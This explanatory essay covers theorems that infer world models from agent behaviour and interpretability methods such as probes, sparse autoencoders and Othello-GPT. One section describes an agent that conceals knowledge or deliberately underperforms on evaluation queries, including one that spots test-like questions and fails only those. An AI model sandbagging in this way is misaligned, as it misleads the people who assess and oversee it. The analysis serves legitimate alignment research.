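The method doesn't break down when the worst-case condition fails, which is encouraging because real agents will almost always fail completely at something. However, every agent in the experiment chose its actions by planning with an explicit model of its environment. The algorithm had no access to that model, but it was working backwards through a calculation that the experimenters had built in. The experiment didn't include any model-free agents, for which the theorem is most surprising.

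### Agents with one step or one goal

At $n = 1$ the theorem gives no useful bound, and a second theorem in the same paper, about *myopic* agents (those that pursue only goals about the next state), shows that no better proof could give one. If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so a record of perfect myopic choices is consistent with the chance of a fall being any value from 0 to 1. The choices do rank the actions. If a myopic robot waits when its goal is to keep the shelf up, adding a box must be at least as risky as waiting, but the choice doesn't determine the size of either risk.

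An agent that pursues a single goal over a long period also reveals little. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who at first treats every transition function as equally likely. The observer then learns that a deterministic policy is optimal for some reward function, which can be any function that doesn't reward all states equally. They prove that this conveys exactly $|S|\log_2|A|$ bits of information about the environment, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the number of actions. In almost every environment, each state has one best action, and before seeing the policy the observer has no reason to expect one action more than another. For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the policy conveys about 46 bits, but fully describing the environment takes 1,900 independent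 probabilities.

Recovering the whole transition function from an agent therefore requires goals that are varied as well as long. Harwood and colleagues consider the goals used in the original theorem unnatural, because succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. I think this is the right part of the theorem to question. A robot could excel at every job a warehouse is likely to give it and still be poor at guessing whether ten attempts will produce more than three falls.

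### Changing the world instead of the goal

The earlier paper *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) kept the agent's goal fixed and varied its environment. Levine introduces the result with a thermostat, which works only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. If someone wires its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will chill the room it used to warm. An agent that kept succeeding through all such rewirings would need to know what each mechanism does.

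Levine shows how behaviour can reveal this knowledge with an example in which an agent chooses between two treatments, and a patient's hidden type determines which one can work. Suppose treatment A cures 90 per cent of type 1 patients and nobody else, while B cures 60 per cent of type 0 patients and nobody else. An experimenter sets the share of type 1 patients to $\alpha$ and tells the agent this share, but the agent can't see any patient's type. As $\alpha$ rises, a perfect agent switches from B to A when $0.9\alpha = 0.6(1-\alpha)$, which is at $\alpha = 0.4$. An observer can infer from this switching point alone that A's cure rate among type 1 patients is 1.5 times B's cure rate among type 0 patients. Mixing other pairs of interventions produces more switches, each of which gives another equation.

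Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments of the kind they study, enough of these equations determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the agent's score. When the agent's shortfall is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. If the agent is perfect, the observer recovers the causal graph and the probabilities exactly. The interventions must include hiding some of the agent's observations, and the agent is always told which intervention is in force.

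In the 2024 theorem, the agent's decision can't change the variables that its score depends on, so there is no chain of consequences to predict. The 2025 theorem covers such chains, but its transition function doesn't always determine which of two simultaneous events causes the other. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new environments than to take on new goals in the old one. For example, a robot with a perfect transition table for a warehouse could meet every goal there and still make mistakes after somebody wrapped the joints in foam.

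### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem requires a deterministic agent that can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both requirements. The guarantee is weaker for an agent that chooses at random, because it can succeed partly by hedging. At depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.25, the error bound for a transition with $P = 0.5$ is about 0.14, compared with 0.08 for a deterministic agent. The failure rate also has to be below 0.5, because an agent could always get at least half of the best achievable chance of success by tossing a coin between the two halves of every question, and its behaviour would then reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

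The extension to hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no skill at navigation. Without a deadline, an agent that moves at random will eventually return to the shelf as often as it needs to, so it only has to make the right first move. But the goals still refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. An agent that saw nothing could hardly learn the right first moves from its own experience, so it is difficult to see how training would produce one that met the standard.

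If the goals instead referred to what the agent observes, the result would not hold in general. For example, in a world where everything looks the same to the agent, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from the policy. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might fail if agents had to be quick.

In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav take a different approach to partly hidden environments (POMDPs). They assume that the environment periodically resets, so an experimenter can recreate the same history of observations and repeatedly question the agent from that point. An agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must then encode a model that predicts its *observations*, which seems closer to what an agent could actually learn. The resets don't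 have to be perfect. Accepting histories that leave the agent with nearly the same belief adds a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed.

### What the questions cost

The full transition function has $|S|^2|A|$ entries, one for every combination of state, action and next state. In the experiment's environment, that is 2,000 entries. With fifty attempts per question, an observer who halves the range of possible $k$ each time needs about six questions per entry, or 12,000 in total. But the number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact about the world. If a state records whether each of ten shelves is loaded, there are 1,024 states and, with five actions, over five million entries. With thirty shelves, there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries. An observer can limit the questions to entries that matter to a particular plan, but has to know in advance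 which those are.

The questions can also be very long. The formal version of a goal such as "at most twenty falls in fifty attempts" lists every acceptable sequence of outcomes, and the two halves of a fifty-attempt question together list over $10^{15}$ sequences. Cifuentes shows that questions with two sequences are enough. If the chance of a fall is 0.30, a perfect robot prefers three safe loads in a row (0.343) to a single fall, but prefers a single fall to four safe loads in a row (0.240). Those two choices imply that the chance is between 0.276 and 0.318. If the failure rate is below 0.5, the error with this method shrinks as $\log n / n$, faster than in the original bound.

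When an agent chooses at random, these proofs assume that the observer knows the exact probability of each choice. Someone who sees only the choices has to estimate the probabilities, which is hardest around the switching point, where the agent may have only a slight preference. Distinguishing a 55 per cent preference from an even split takes around 400 repetitions at the usual level of confidence. For the causal theorem, Levine poses the open problem of how many experiments it would take to recover the causal graph, and its probabilities to a given accuracy, if each query returns one sampled action. Levine also asks how this number depends on the agent's shortfall, and suggests starting with diagrams that have only two variables, where one can calculate exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour.

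Checking that the agent is good enough may be harder than asking the questions. Richens and colleagues consider it an advantage that their approach assumes competence, which people can measure. But the failure rate compares the agent with the best achievable chance, which on these questions depends on the unknown $P$. An observer who doesn't know how often shelves fall can't tell whether turning left at $k = 2$ was a mistake. The observer could find out by having the robot make the attempts, but that would measure the risk directly. In practice, people would have to test the agent where they already know the answers and trust that it is as competent where they don't. Richens and colleagues also expect that agents can meet the standard only where the dynamics are feasible to learn, which may exclude much of what goes on in a hospital or an economy.

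### An agent that tries its best

The observer must supply the list of states and know what the agent is trying to achieve. A robot that turns left at $k = 2$ might believe that the chance of a fall is 0.2. Or it might know that the chance is 0.3 and have an aversion to falls left over from training. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both a goal and a model from behaviour alone, because many pairs fit the same behaviour. Giving the robot a goal removes this ambiguity only if the robot adopts that goal.

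The theorem's condition covers every goal up to the given depth, so a system that conceals what it knows or deliberately underperforms on the relevant questions doesn't meet it. Suppose the robot answers as though shelves never fell. At $k = 0$ it turns left, which has a 0.028 chance of success, although turning right has a 0.972 chance. Its failure rate on that question is 0.97, so a guarantee based on $\delta = 0.5$ no longer applies. The algorithm doesn't detect this and returns an estimate of about zero. An observer who reads only the first action never sees the robot fail.

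The bound limits how much a system can hide while performing well. In the ten-attempt example, a robot that keeps its failure rate within 0.5 can lower the estimate to 0.2 but no further. Rare events are the exception, because a perfect agent asked about fifty attempts gives the same answers whether the risk is 1 per cent or zero. A capable system might also recognize questions of this unusual form and do badly on them while doing well at everything that people check.

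An agent can fail to meet the condition without intending to deceive. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know its environment well but plan badly, in which case their algorithm could miss knowledge that a probe would find. Training a robot to be safe could have a similar effect. One of the two options in each question about falling shelves requires more falls, and the robot might refuse that option whatever the odds, which would make every shelf look perfectly safe.

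### The true dynamics or the agent's beliefs

Richens and colleagues aim to recover how the environment behaves, not what the agent believes about it. A robot might believe the chance of a fall is 0.1 when it is actually 0.3. In the ten-attempt example, this robot would switch at $k = 1$, choosing an option with a 0.149 chance of success over one with a 0.851 chance. Its failure rate would then be 0.82, so it would not be competent enough for a guarantee based on $\delta = 0.5$ to apply.

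They also offer a variant for agents like this one. It measures success by the agent's own model and requires the agent to come within $\delta$ of the best chance of success that this model allows. The algorithm and the error bound stay the same, but the algorithm now recovers the agent's model, so it returns 0.1 for this robot. Older results, such as Savage's theorem in decision theory, also attribute beliefs to an agent based on its choices, but they require the agent to rank all its options according to strict axioms of rationality. The variant needs only a policy roughly consistent with the agent's beliefs.

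The variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that one exists. An observer who gets the answer 0.1 also can't tell from the answers alone whether shelves rarely fall or the robot is wrong about them. This matters because checking whether a plan is safe requires the true risk, while predicting what the robot will do next requires its belief.

Both versions concern what an observer can calculate from the policy, not how the agent uses the model. Richens and colleagues make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

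## Why a model implied by behaviour need not be a part of the system

Richens and colleagues' query algorithm uses only an agent's policy, which they count as an advantage because the algorithm works even when a company keeps a network's weights private. But any algorithm that uses only the policy gives the same result for two systems that always choose the same actions, even if one holds an explicit world model and the other has no part that anyone would call a model.

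A theorem that assumes only good performance has the same limit. It could show that an agent contains a separate model only if every possible system with that agent's policy contained one, and it is usually easy to construct a system that doesn't.

### Three robots with one policy

In this example, the robot works in a warehouse with a single shelf, which sits on a cracked bracket and is either up or down. Adding a box when the shelf is up brings it down with probability 0.30, and lifting the shelf when it is down always puts it back up. The robot can also turn left or right, which doesn't affect the shelf. An observer asks the same ten-attempt questions as before, one for each threshold $k$. The best policy is again to turn right when $k$ is 0, 1 or 2 and left when it is 3 or more, then add a box whenever the shelf is up and lift the shelf whenever it is down.

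Three robots follow this policy exactly. The *planner* stores the number 0.30. Given $k$, it uses the binomial formula to calculate the chance of at most $k$ falls, and turns left if this is larger than the chance of more than $k$.

The *table* has one row for each of the eleven values of $k$, containing only "left" or "right", and two more rows for adding and lifting. It contains no probabilities. Whoever made it might have filled it in by trial and error or copied the planner's choices.

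The *network* computes two values from $k$ and turns left if $h_1 + 1 > h_2$, where

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; k-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; 5-k).$$

At $k = 2$ the values are 1 and 3, so the network turns right. At $k = 3$ they are both 2, so it turns left. Two other connections from a shelf sensor handle adding and lifting. Training that only rewarded success could have produced these constants. The odds of a fall influenced them, but so did the number of attempts and the rule for choosing a turn. None of the constants is an estimate of anything. If 0 and 6 replaced the 1 and 5 inside the brackets, the network would make the same choices.

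The observer sees each robot turn right three times and then left at $k = 3$, and divides 3 by 10. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof needs competence only on the questions the algorithm asks, and on these all three robots have a failure rate of zero. The robots differ only when something changes:

| Robot | Estimate from the queries | If a repair cuts the chance of a fall to 0.10 | If the question is about 20 attempts |
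|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.30 | change one stored number | switches at $k = 6$, which is correct |
| Table | 0.30 | rewrite the rows for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ | has no rows for this |
| Network | 0.30 | find new constants | still switches at $k = 3$ |

Of the three, only the planner contains a model that an engineer could extract and use for something else. The queries still don't determine which value the engineer would find in it, since a planner that stored 0.27 or 0.34 would also switch at 3.

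Richens and colleagues infer that an agent's activations must encode a world model, because its policy is a function of its activations. For the table, this is true only of the activations on all eleven questions taken together. When the table answers the question for $k = 2$, the active row contains the word "right", which implies only that the chance of a fall is above about 0.26. Someone who recorded every answer could narrow the chance down further, but they would be doing a calculation that the table never does.

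### The agent-like structure problem

Perhaps tables and tangled networks are possible in principle but almost never occur in systems that are good at something difficult. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) describes what a proof of this would need to show. The proof would start with a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of their possible states. It would then show that the probability of the system having an internal world model and a search process approaches 1 as the system grows larger or optimizes harder. Another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered $5,000 for a proof, and Wentworth wrote the post partly to explain which proofs would not address the problem.

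For Wentworth, a world model is a subsystem that, apart from random noise, interacts with everything else only through a narrow interface. Observations go in, the search process sends it queries, and the system's goal can refer to things in it. The planner's stored number roughly fits this description, because the rest of the planner uses it only by looking it up. Wentworth's rule for proofs is that "behavior equivalence gets no credit", and he gives the good regulator theorem as an example of a result that would get none. He also rules out solutions that assume an environment with no hidden state, so the original theorem of Richens and colleagues would fail on both counts.

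In the comments on Wentworth's post, Thane Ruthenis explains why one might expect the claim to be true. To control something far away, a system has to predict how the rest of the world will interfere and counter that interference in advance. He imagines a thermostat that can keep a room warm while a hostile civilization tries to cool it. A fixed list of responses would hardly be enough. But Ruthenis adds that any internal process that makes such control possible would be a world model by definition, and under that definition the process could be as tangled as the network's computations.

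### Flint's construction

Alex Flint's comment on the same post describes an agent that plans well without ever storing a world model. It starts from an arbitrary plan $x$ and repeats three steps. It samples $N$ candidate models $m_1, \dots, m_N$ of the world, gives each a weight $w(m_i)$ according to how well it meets the modelling objective, and adjusts the plan slightly in the direction that would improve it under each model, in proportion to that model's weight. If $U(x, m)$ is how well plan $x$ would do if $m$ were true, and $\eta$ is a small step size, the adjustment is

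$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(m_i)\,\nabla_x U(x, m_i).$$

Suppose the agent is planning how heavily to load a shelf, and the record shows three falls in ten attempts. The agent samples models in which the chance of a fall is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. If each model is weighted by the probability it assigns to the record, the 0.3 model counts more than four times as much as the 0.1 model and a little over twice as much as the 0.5 model. Each model raises or lowers the planned load. The agent then discards all three and samples again.

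Averaged over many samples, the plan moves in the same direction as it would for an agent that first worked out the probability of every model and then planned with those probabilities. Flint therefore expects both agents to settle on the same plan. But someone who searched the sampling agent's memory would never find its overall picture of the world, and Flint thinks it might be very hard to separate the modelling from the planning even with the machine code.

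One reader objected that the agent still has to do the modelling somewhere. This is partly right, because the program contains both the weighting rule and the record of falls. Together they determine how probable each model is, so a person who could identify the rule could run it separately and recover a model. The construction is a bigger problem for someone looking for stored beliefs in a trained network, because nobody has marked which computation is the weighting rule.

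Flint argues that separating modelling from planning can't be what makes an agent optimal, because every agent that separates them has a counterpart that mixes them and eventually reaches the same plan. But he accepts that the mixed version will generally need more computation. The separated agent can model the world once and use the result for every plan it considers, whereas the mixed one has to weigh new candidates against the evidence at every step, and most of them will be poor. He says it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to keep modelling and planning separate.

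Wentworth doesn't respond to this construction in the thread, but he does answer Flint's separate question of whether a single system that steers the world without a model or planning would disprove the claim. He says it could in principle, but that a counterexample might only reveal something missing from the problem statement. For example, the counterexample might work only under very specific conditions or be very unlikely to arise by chance. He says a real disproof would have to show that nothing much like the claim is true.

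Flint then suggested some naive cases, including a computer programmed to wait a day and then take over other machines through an unknown security flaw. Adam Jermyn replied that this program would steer the world only until someone fixed the flaw, whereas an agent with a model could look for another. Eigil Rischel objected that such a program is very unlikely to exist unless a programmer, who does have a world model, wrote it. Flint answered that a person is far more complicated than a single exploit, so by that reasoning the programmer is even less likely to exist.

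This standard for disproof makes sense while people are still working out how to state the conjecture. It is less reassuring for anyone who wants to rely on the conjecture now, because each repair adds a condition that someone would have to check in a real network.

### What could force a separate model

The most obvious extra condition is a limit on size. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out how large a table has to be, even with the best possible compression. A table with $N$ cells, in which the $i$-th distinct entry appears $n_i$ times, takes up at least

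$$\sum_i n_i \log_2 \frac{N}{n_i} \text{ bits.}$$

For $q$ different questions with equal numbers of "left" and "right" answers, this comes to $q(\log_2 q + 3)$. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 16 billion bits, so if it correctly answered more than about 500 million such questions, it could not be using a table alone. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (Harwood, 2025) calls this a "very weak" selection theorem. The theorem excludes programs that are nothing but a table, but Harwood agrees with commenters that a program could do some calculation first and look up the rest. The theorem also doesn't exclude the small network above, which has no rows.

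In the one-shelf warehouse, a size limit could even favour the table, because eleven words take less space than a program for binomial probabilities. Harwood makes the same point about any system that has to handle only a few inputs.

A limit on length doesn't exclude Flint's agent either, since its program is only a few lines long. The agent is slow, whereas a table is fast but long, so a theorem would probably need to limit computation as well as length. Another of Flint's examples suggests why speed might matter. He imagines a computer that builds simple robots, observes which ones gather the most of some resource, and deploys more like them the next day. If this process contains a world model, it is spread over the computer, the robots and the world. To speed the process up, engineers could train a predictor on video from the robots and then search for designs that the predictor rates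 highly. The system would then clearly contain a world model, which the engineers added only to make the process faster. But Flint points out that human engineers favour this design, and he doubts that every natural process would arrive at it.

Varied tasks should also help. A robot can get through any loop-free maze without a map by following the left-hand wall, but no single trick will work if it also has to deal with open floors and moving obstacles. A varied enough set of tasks may also favour a component that the whole system can reuse. Suppose a robot does twenty kinds of job that depend on the strength of a hundred brackets. A separate habit for each combination of job and bracket would require 2,000 settings, and twenty of them would have to change whenever a bracket wore out. One shared estimate per bracket and one rule per job would require 120 settings, and only one would have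 to change.

This is a good reason to expect shared components, but not a proof. A very large network may have room for all 2,000 settings, and if the brackets never change, it gains little from storing each estimate only once. Among existing results, Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem comes closest to showing that a system must have a shared component. In it, a robot has to act on a short note it wrote before it knew its orders. The theorem assumes that the note is a distinct part of the robot, so to apply the result to a trained network, a researcher would first have to find a similar bottleneck there.

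### Attempts at a theorem

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) combines several of these conditions. It proposes running every policy in a wide range of environments, discarding those that perform badly, and then discarding those with long descriptions. A lookup table needs a row for every sequence of observations it might receive, so its length grows exponentially with time, and the limit on description length should eliminate it if the run is long enough.

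Altair hopes to find a function $g$ such that every remaining policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\text{structure}(\pi) \ge g(T, \ell, \varepsilon),$$

where $T$ is how long the policy has run, $\ell$ is the limit on its length and $\varepsilon$ is how far its performance may fall below the ideal. Someone who knew a network's size, running time and performance could then calculate the least amount of agent-like structure it must have. Ideally, $g$ would approach its maximum as $T$ increased and $\ell$ and $\varepsilon$ decreased, with $\ell$ never falling below the length needed to describe an ideal agent.

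The left-hand side has no definition so far. Altair's working idea is that an agent consists of a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values, but nobody on the project had a way to measure how close a given program comes to this, so he doesn't even call the proposal a conjecture. He also accepts that some policies might perform perfectly without any agent-like structure, and would find a proof of that just as exciting. A wiki page from Dovetail, Altair and Harwood's research group, still describes the *Agent structure problem* as a "pre-formal conjecture".

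Dovetail's finished theorems are about behaviour. Harwood and colleagues present their result on reward-maximizing policies as relevant to the problem, but say they make no claims about the form or implementation of a model. An optimal policy conveys the same number of bits about the environment whether a planner or a lookup table implements it. Harwood and colleagues plan to extend the result to agents that have memory, choose at random or are slightly suboptimal. This would make it more realistic but still wouldn't show where the information is in the agent. Cifuentes also treats the agent as a black box.

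### When the information is outside the network

A fourth robot has the planner's arithmetic in its weights but reads the odds from a note taped to the shelf that says "3 falls in 10". It makes the same choices as the other three robots, and the queries again give 0.30. If someone changes the 3 on the note to a 1, the robot starts switching at $k = 1$. If someone removes the note, the robot has no odds to use in its calculation. Its world model consists of the weights and the note together, so an engineer who extracted only the weights would get the arithmetic without the odds.

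Many AI agents resemble this robot. They work from instructions in their *context* (the text and images given to the network along with its task), keep written notes and call on other software. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer from screenshots. It defines the policy as $\pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, a_{<t}, L, M)$, so each action depends on past screenshots and actions, the instruction $L$ and a tutorial $M$. A separate world model can predict the screenshot that would follow each of several possible actions but, as the paper's title reports, agents with a tutorial gain little from it. The tutorial may already show what follows each click, or the agents may not need predictions if the tutorial tells them what to do. Either way, the policy belongs to the network and the tutorial together, and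 the same network with a different tutorial would have a different policy.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues needs a boundary between the agent and its environment, and whether the theorem applies to the robot with the note depends on where somebody draws that boundary. Suppose the robot must read the note before it can answer. Each half of an either-or question requires a particular turn as the first action. If the note is part of the environment, reading it counts as an action, so the robot fails every question and the theorem guarantees nothing about it. If the note is part of the agent, reading it is a step in the agent's internal processing, so the robot answers every question perfectly and its policy determines the odds.

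*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and describes agents that their environment both computes and modifies, so the agent has no protected interior. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats an agent as a physical system with parts that other things can change and models that have to fit inside the world they describe. Altair leaves such agents out of his formalization because they would make an already difficult problem harder.

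The practical way to use an agent's world model is to count as "inside" the agent everything that has to stay the same for it to keep its policy. For the fourth robot, this includes the note. For an agent that looks up risks in a company database, it includes the database, and any estimate recovered from the agent's choices may be out of date as soon as somebody edits an entry. People can read a note or a database without decoding any activations, but they would still have to check that the agent uses what is written there. A robot with 0.30 both in its weights and on a note would behave the same whether it used the note or ignored it.

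## Finding world models inside trained networks

Someone could find out whether the robot uses the 0.30 in its weights or the 0.30 on its note by changing one of them and watching what the robot does. Researchers look for world models inside neural networks in much the same way, but they first have to find which activations represent the information they want to change, because nobody has labelled them.

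### Probes, controls and interventions

The search usually starts with a probe. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations $a$ at one point in the network, and labels each record with the property of interest, such as whether the bracket was cracked. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations,

$$\hat f = w \cdot a + b,$$

with $w$ and $b$ chosen to bring $\hat f$ as close as possible to the labels. A nonlinear probe uses a small neural network instead of the sum.

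An accurate probe doesn't prove that the network has computed the property. Some form of the robot's camera picture passes through its network even before training, and a powerful enough probe could find the crack in the picture by itself. Researchers therefore measure how much better the probe does than *controls*, which are probes of the same kind trained on a network with random weights or on the trained network with shuffled labels.

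The trained network might contain the information but never use it, so the last step is an intervention. The researcher changes the activations until the probe classifies an undamaged bracket as cracked, then checks whether the robot treats the bracket as it would a cracked one.

### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-known example involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

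In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. The network, Othello-GPT, received no rules and no picture of the board, only 60 arbitrary symbols for the squares where players can put a disc. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Li and colleagues also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate was only 0.02 per cent, so memorized games can't explain the result.

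They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27 per cent on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probe got 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 26 per cent for nonlinear probes on an untrained network. Without the untrained network for comparison, an error rate of 26 per cent might have looked informative, since always guessing "empty" is wrong about half the time.

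For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it differently. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or illegal move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the most convincing part of the study, because the network can't have memorized its responses to those boards.

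Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe is enough if it is trained to label discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, rather than black and white. Their linear probe got 99.6 per cent of squares right, compared with 75 per cent for black and white. Black and white labels are harder for a linear probe because the players alternate. If a number in the activations is positive for the current player's discs and negative for the opponent's, converting it to black and white means reversing its sign on every second move, which no fixed weighted sum can do.

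The simpler encoding also made the network easier to control. Adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations flipped a disc and reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced the error from 2.73 to 0.02. Nanda and colleagues had to make the change at several layers for it to work, possibly because later layers can undo a change made at only one.

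### State or dynamics?

Both Othello studies found a representation of the board state. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction in the activations that encodes which squares the latest move flipped. Subtracting it made the network predict moves as if the disc had not flipped, though less reliably, with an average error of 0.49. They also found that the network works out which squares are empty by copying earlier moves forward in its first layer. Working out the colours is harder, and neither study located the full procedure.

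Still, one can use the network to predict the consequences of a hypothetical move without understanding that procedure, by adding the move to the list, running the network again, and reading the new board with the probe. Together, the network and probe approximate Othello's transition function. Their accuracy on whole boards is lower than the 99.6 per cent for single squares. If errors across the 64 squares were independent, about 23 per cent of boards would contain at least one mistake.

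The network also doesn't seem to depend on its board representation alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of a game onwards, all the legal moves were often correct in an earlier layer than the full board was. They suggest that the network has simpler shortcuts for late positions, when most empty squares are legal moves. But changing the board representation in late positions still changed the predictions, so the network apparently uses both. An engineer who extracted only the board would miss part of how the network predicts moves.

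A network that predicts well may not contain a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues trained a network that gave accurate directions for New York taxis, but the street map implied by its answers included many impossible streets.

### Searching without a list of concepts

Li and colleagues missed the linear encoding because they were looking for black and white pieces. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. Thinking of the right variables in advance would be much harder for a network that models a hospital.

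*Sparse autoencoders* are meant to find the variables without a list. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of directions $d_i$, called features, while using only a few at a time. If $f_i(a) \ge 0$ is the strength of feature $i$, training minimizes

$$\Big\|\,a - \sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i\,\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(a).$$

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. There are usually far more features than activations, because researchers suspect that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. People then name each feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest. One of the robot's features might be strongest when a bracket is cracked, even though nobody had searched for that concept.

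Training a second autoencoder can produce different features, which suggests that these features are not the network's own variables. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights shared about 30 per cent of their features. The features also don't seem to be complete or basic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues showed that larger autoencoders capture information that smaller ones miss, and that a single feature can often be broken down further.

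The practical results have also been disappointing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that probes built on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes in conditions that should have favoured the features, such as scarce or unreliable labels.

These findings make it hard to treat a list of features as an inventory of a network's world model. Researchers can still use the method to find candidate properties that nobody had thought of, then test each one with a probe and an intervention.

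### Predicting the representation in advance

Researchers can also use theory to decide what to look for. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. They then calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after seeing each sequence.

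One of their examples repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random binary digit. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two digits are "01", the next one must be the random digit. If they are "10", either digit could have been the random one, so the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The forecast for the next digit is therefore the same in both cases. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 0.75 probability of being 1 in the second. An observer who remembered only the forecast for the next digit would be unable to tell the two cases apart.

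What the observer needs to keep is the belief $\eta$, a list of probabilities for the hidden states. After symbol $x$, the new belief is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), several fields have independently arrived at the same idea of a smallest summary of the past that is sufficient for predicting the future. Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem uses a similar summary.

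An existing theorem implies that a recurrent network, which has access to the past only through its current internal state, must keep all this information to predict as well as possible. A transformer has access to the whole input, so Shai and colleagues consider it much less obvious that a transformer must keep the information too, which makes their experiment a real test of the theory.

For a three-state process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the plane in a transformer's activations that best matched these beliefs, and the activations formed the same fractal there. The fractal also appeared for inputs they had left out of the regression. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle.

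A second process emits two random bits and then a bit that shows whether they differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between forecasts ($R^2 = 0.31$). The whole pattern appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers.

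The theory predicts what information the network needs, but not that a linear probe can read it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer built by hand to solve the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear form is a finding about trained networks.

In Levine's terms, these experiments found beliefs but not a world-model. A belief is a richer state representation than an Othello board because it includes uncertainty, but predicting the future also requires the matrices $T^{(x)}$. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives the probability of a future sequence $x_1, \dots, x_m$ as $\eta\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_m)} \mathbf{1}$, which uses both the belief $\eta$ and the matrices. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network has a mechanism for updating its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures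 in transformer representations* (2025) comes closer to the dynamics. It studies how attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on earlier symbols, modifies the ideal update.

### A perfect probe that changes nothing

Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the network uses the plane they found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). An ordinary regression probe read the beliefs almost perfectly, but changing the activations along the probe's directions had practically no effect on the network's output.

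To explain this, they consider the main independent directions in which the activations vary. For each direction, the weight that a probe assigns is

$$w = \frac{\text{cov}}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $\text{cov}$ is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the property, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations, $n$ is the number of examples, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. An ordinary probe has $\lambda = 0$. If the activations barely vary along some direction, dividing by $\sigma^2$ turns even a trace of covariance into an enormous weight. In the Mess3 network, more than 90 per cent of the probe's squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$.

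Adding a penalty made the probe less accurate but much better for steering. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty value that worked best in interventions. They also compared both probes with distributed alignment search, a method that picks directions purely for their effect on the output.

| Method | Error in reading beliefs | Error after steering | Variance along its directions |
|---|---|---|---|
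| Probe without penalty | 0.0001 | 0.21 | 0.00000001 |
| Probe with penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 |
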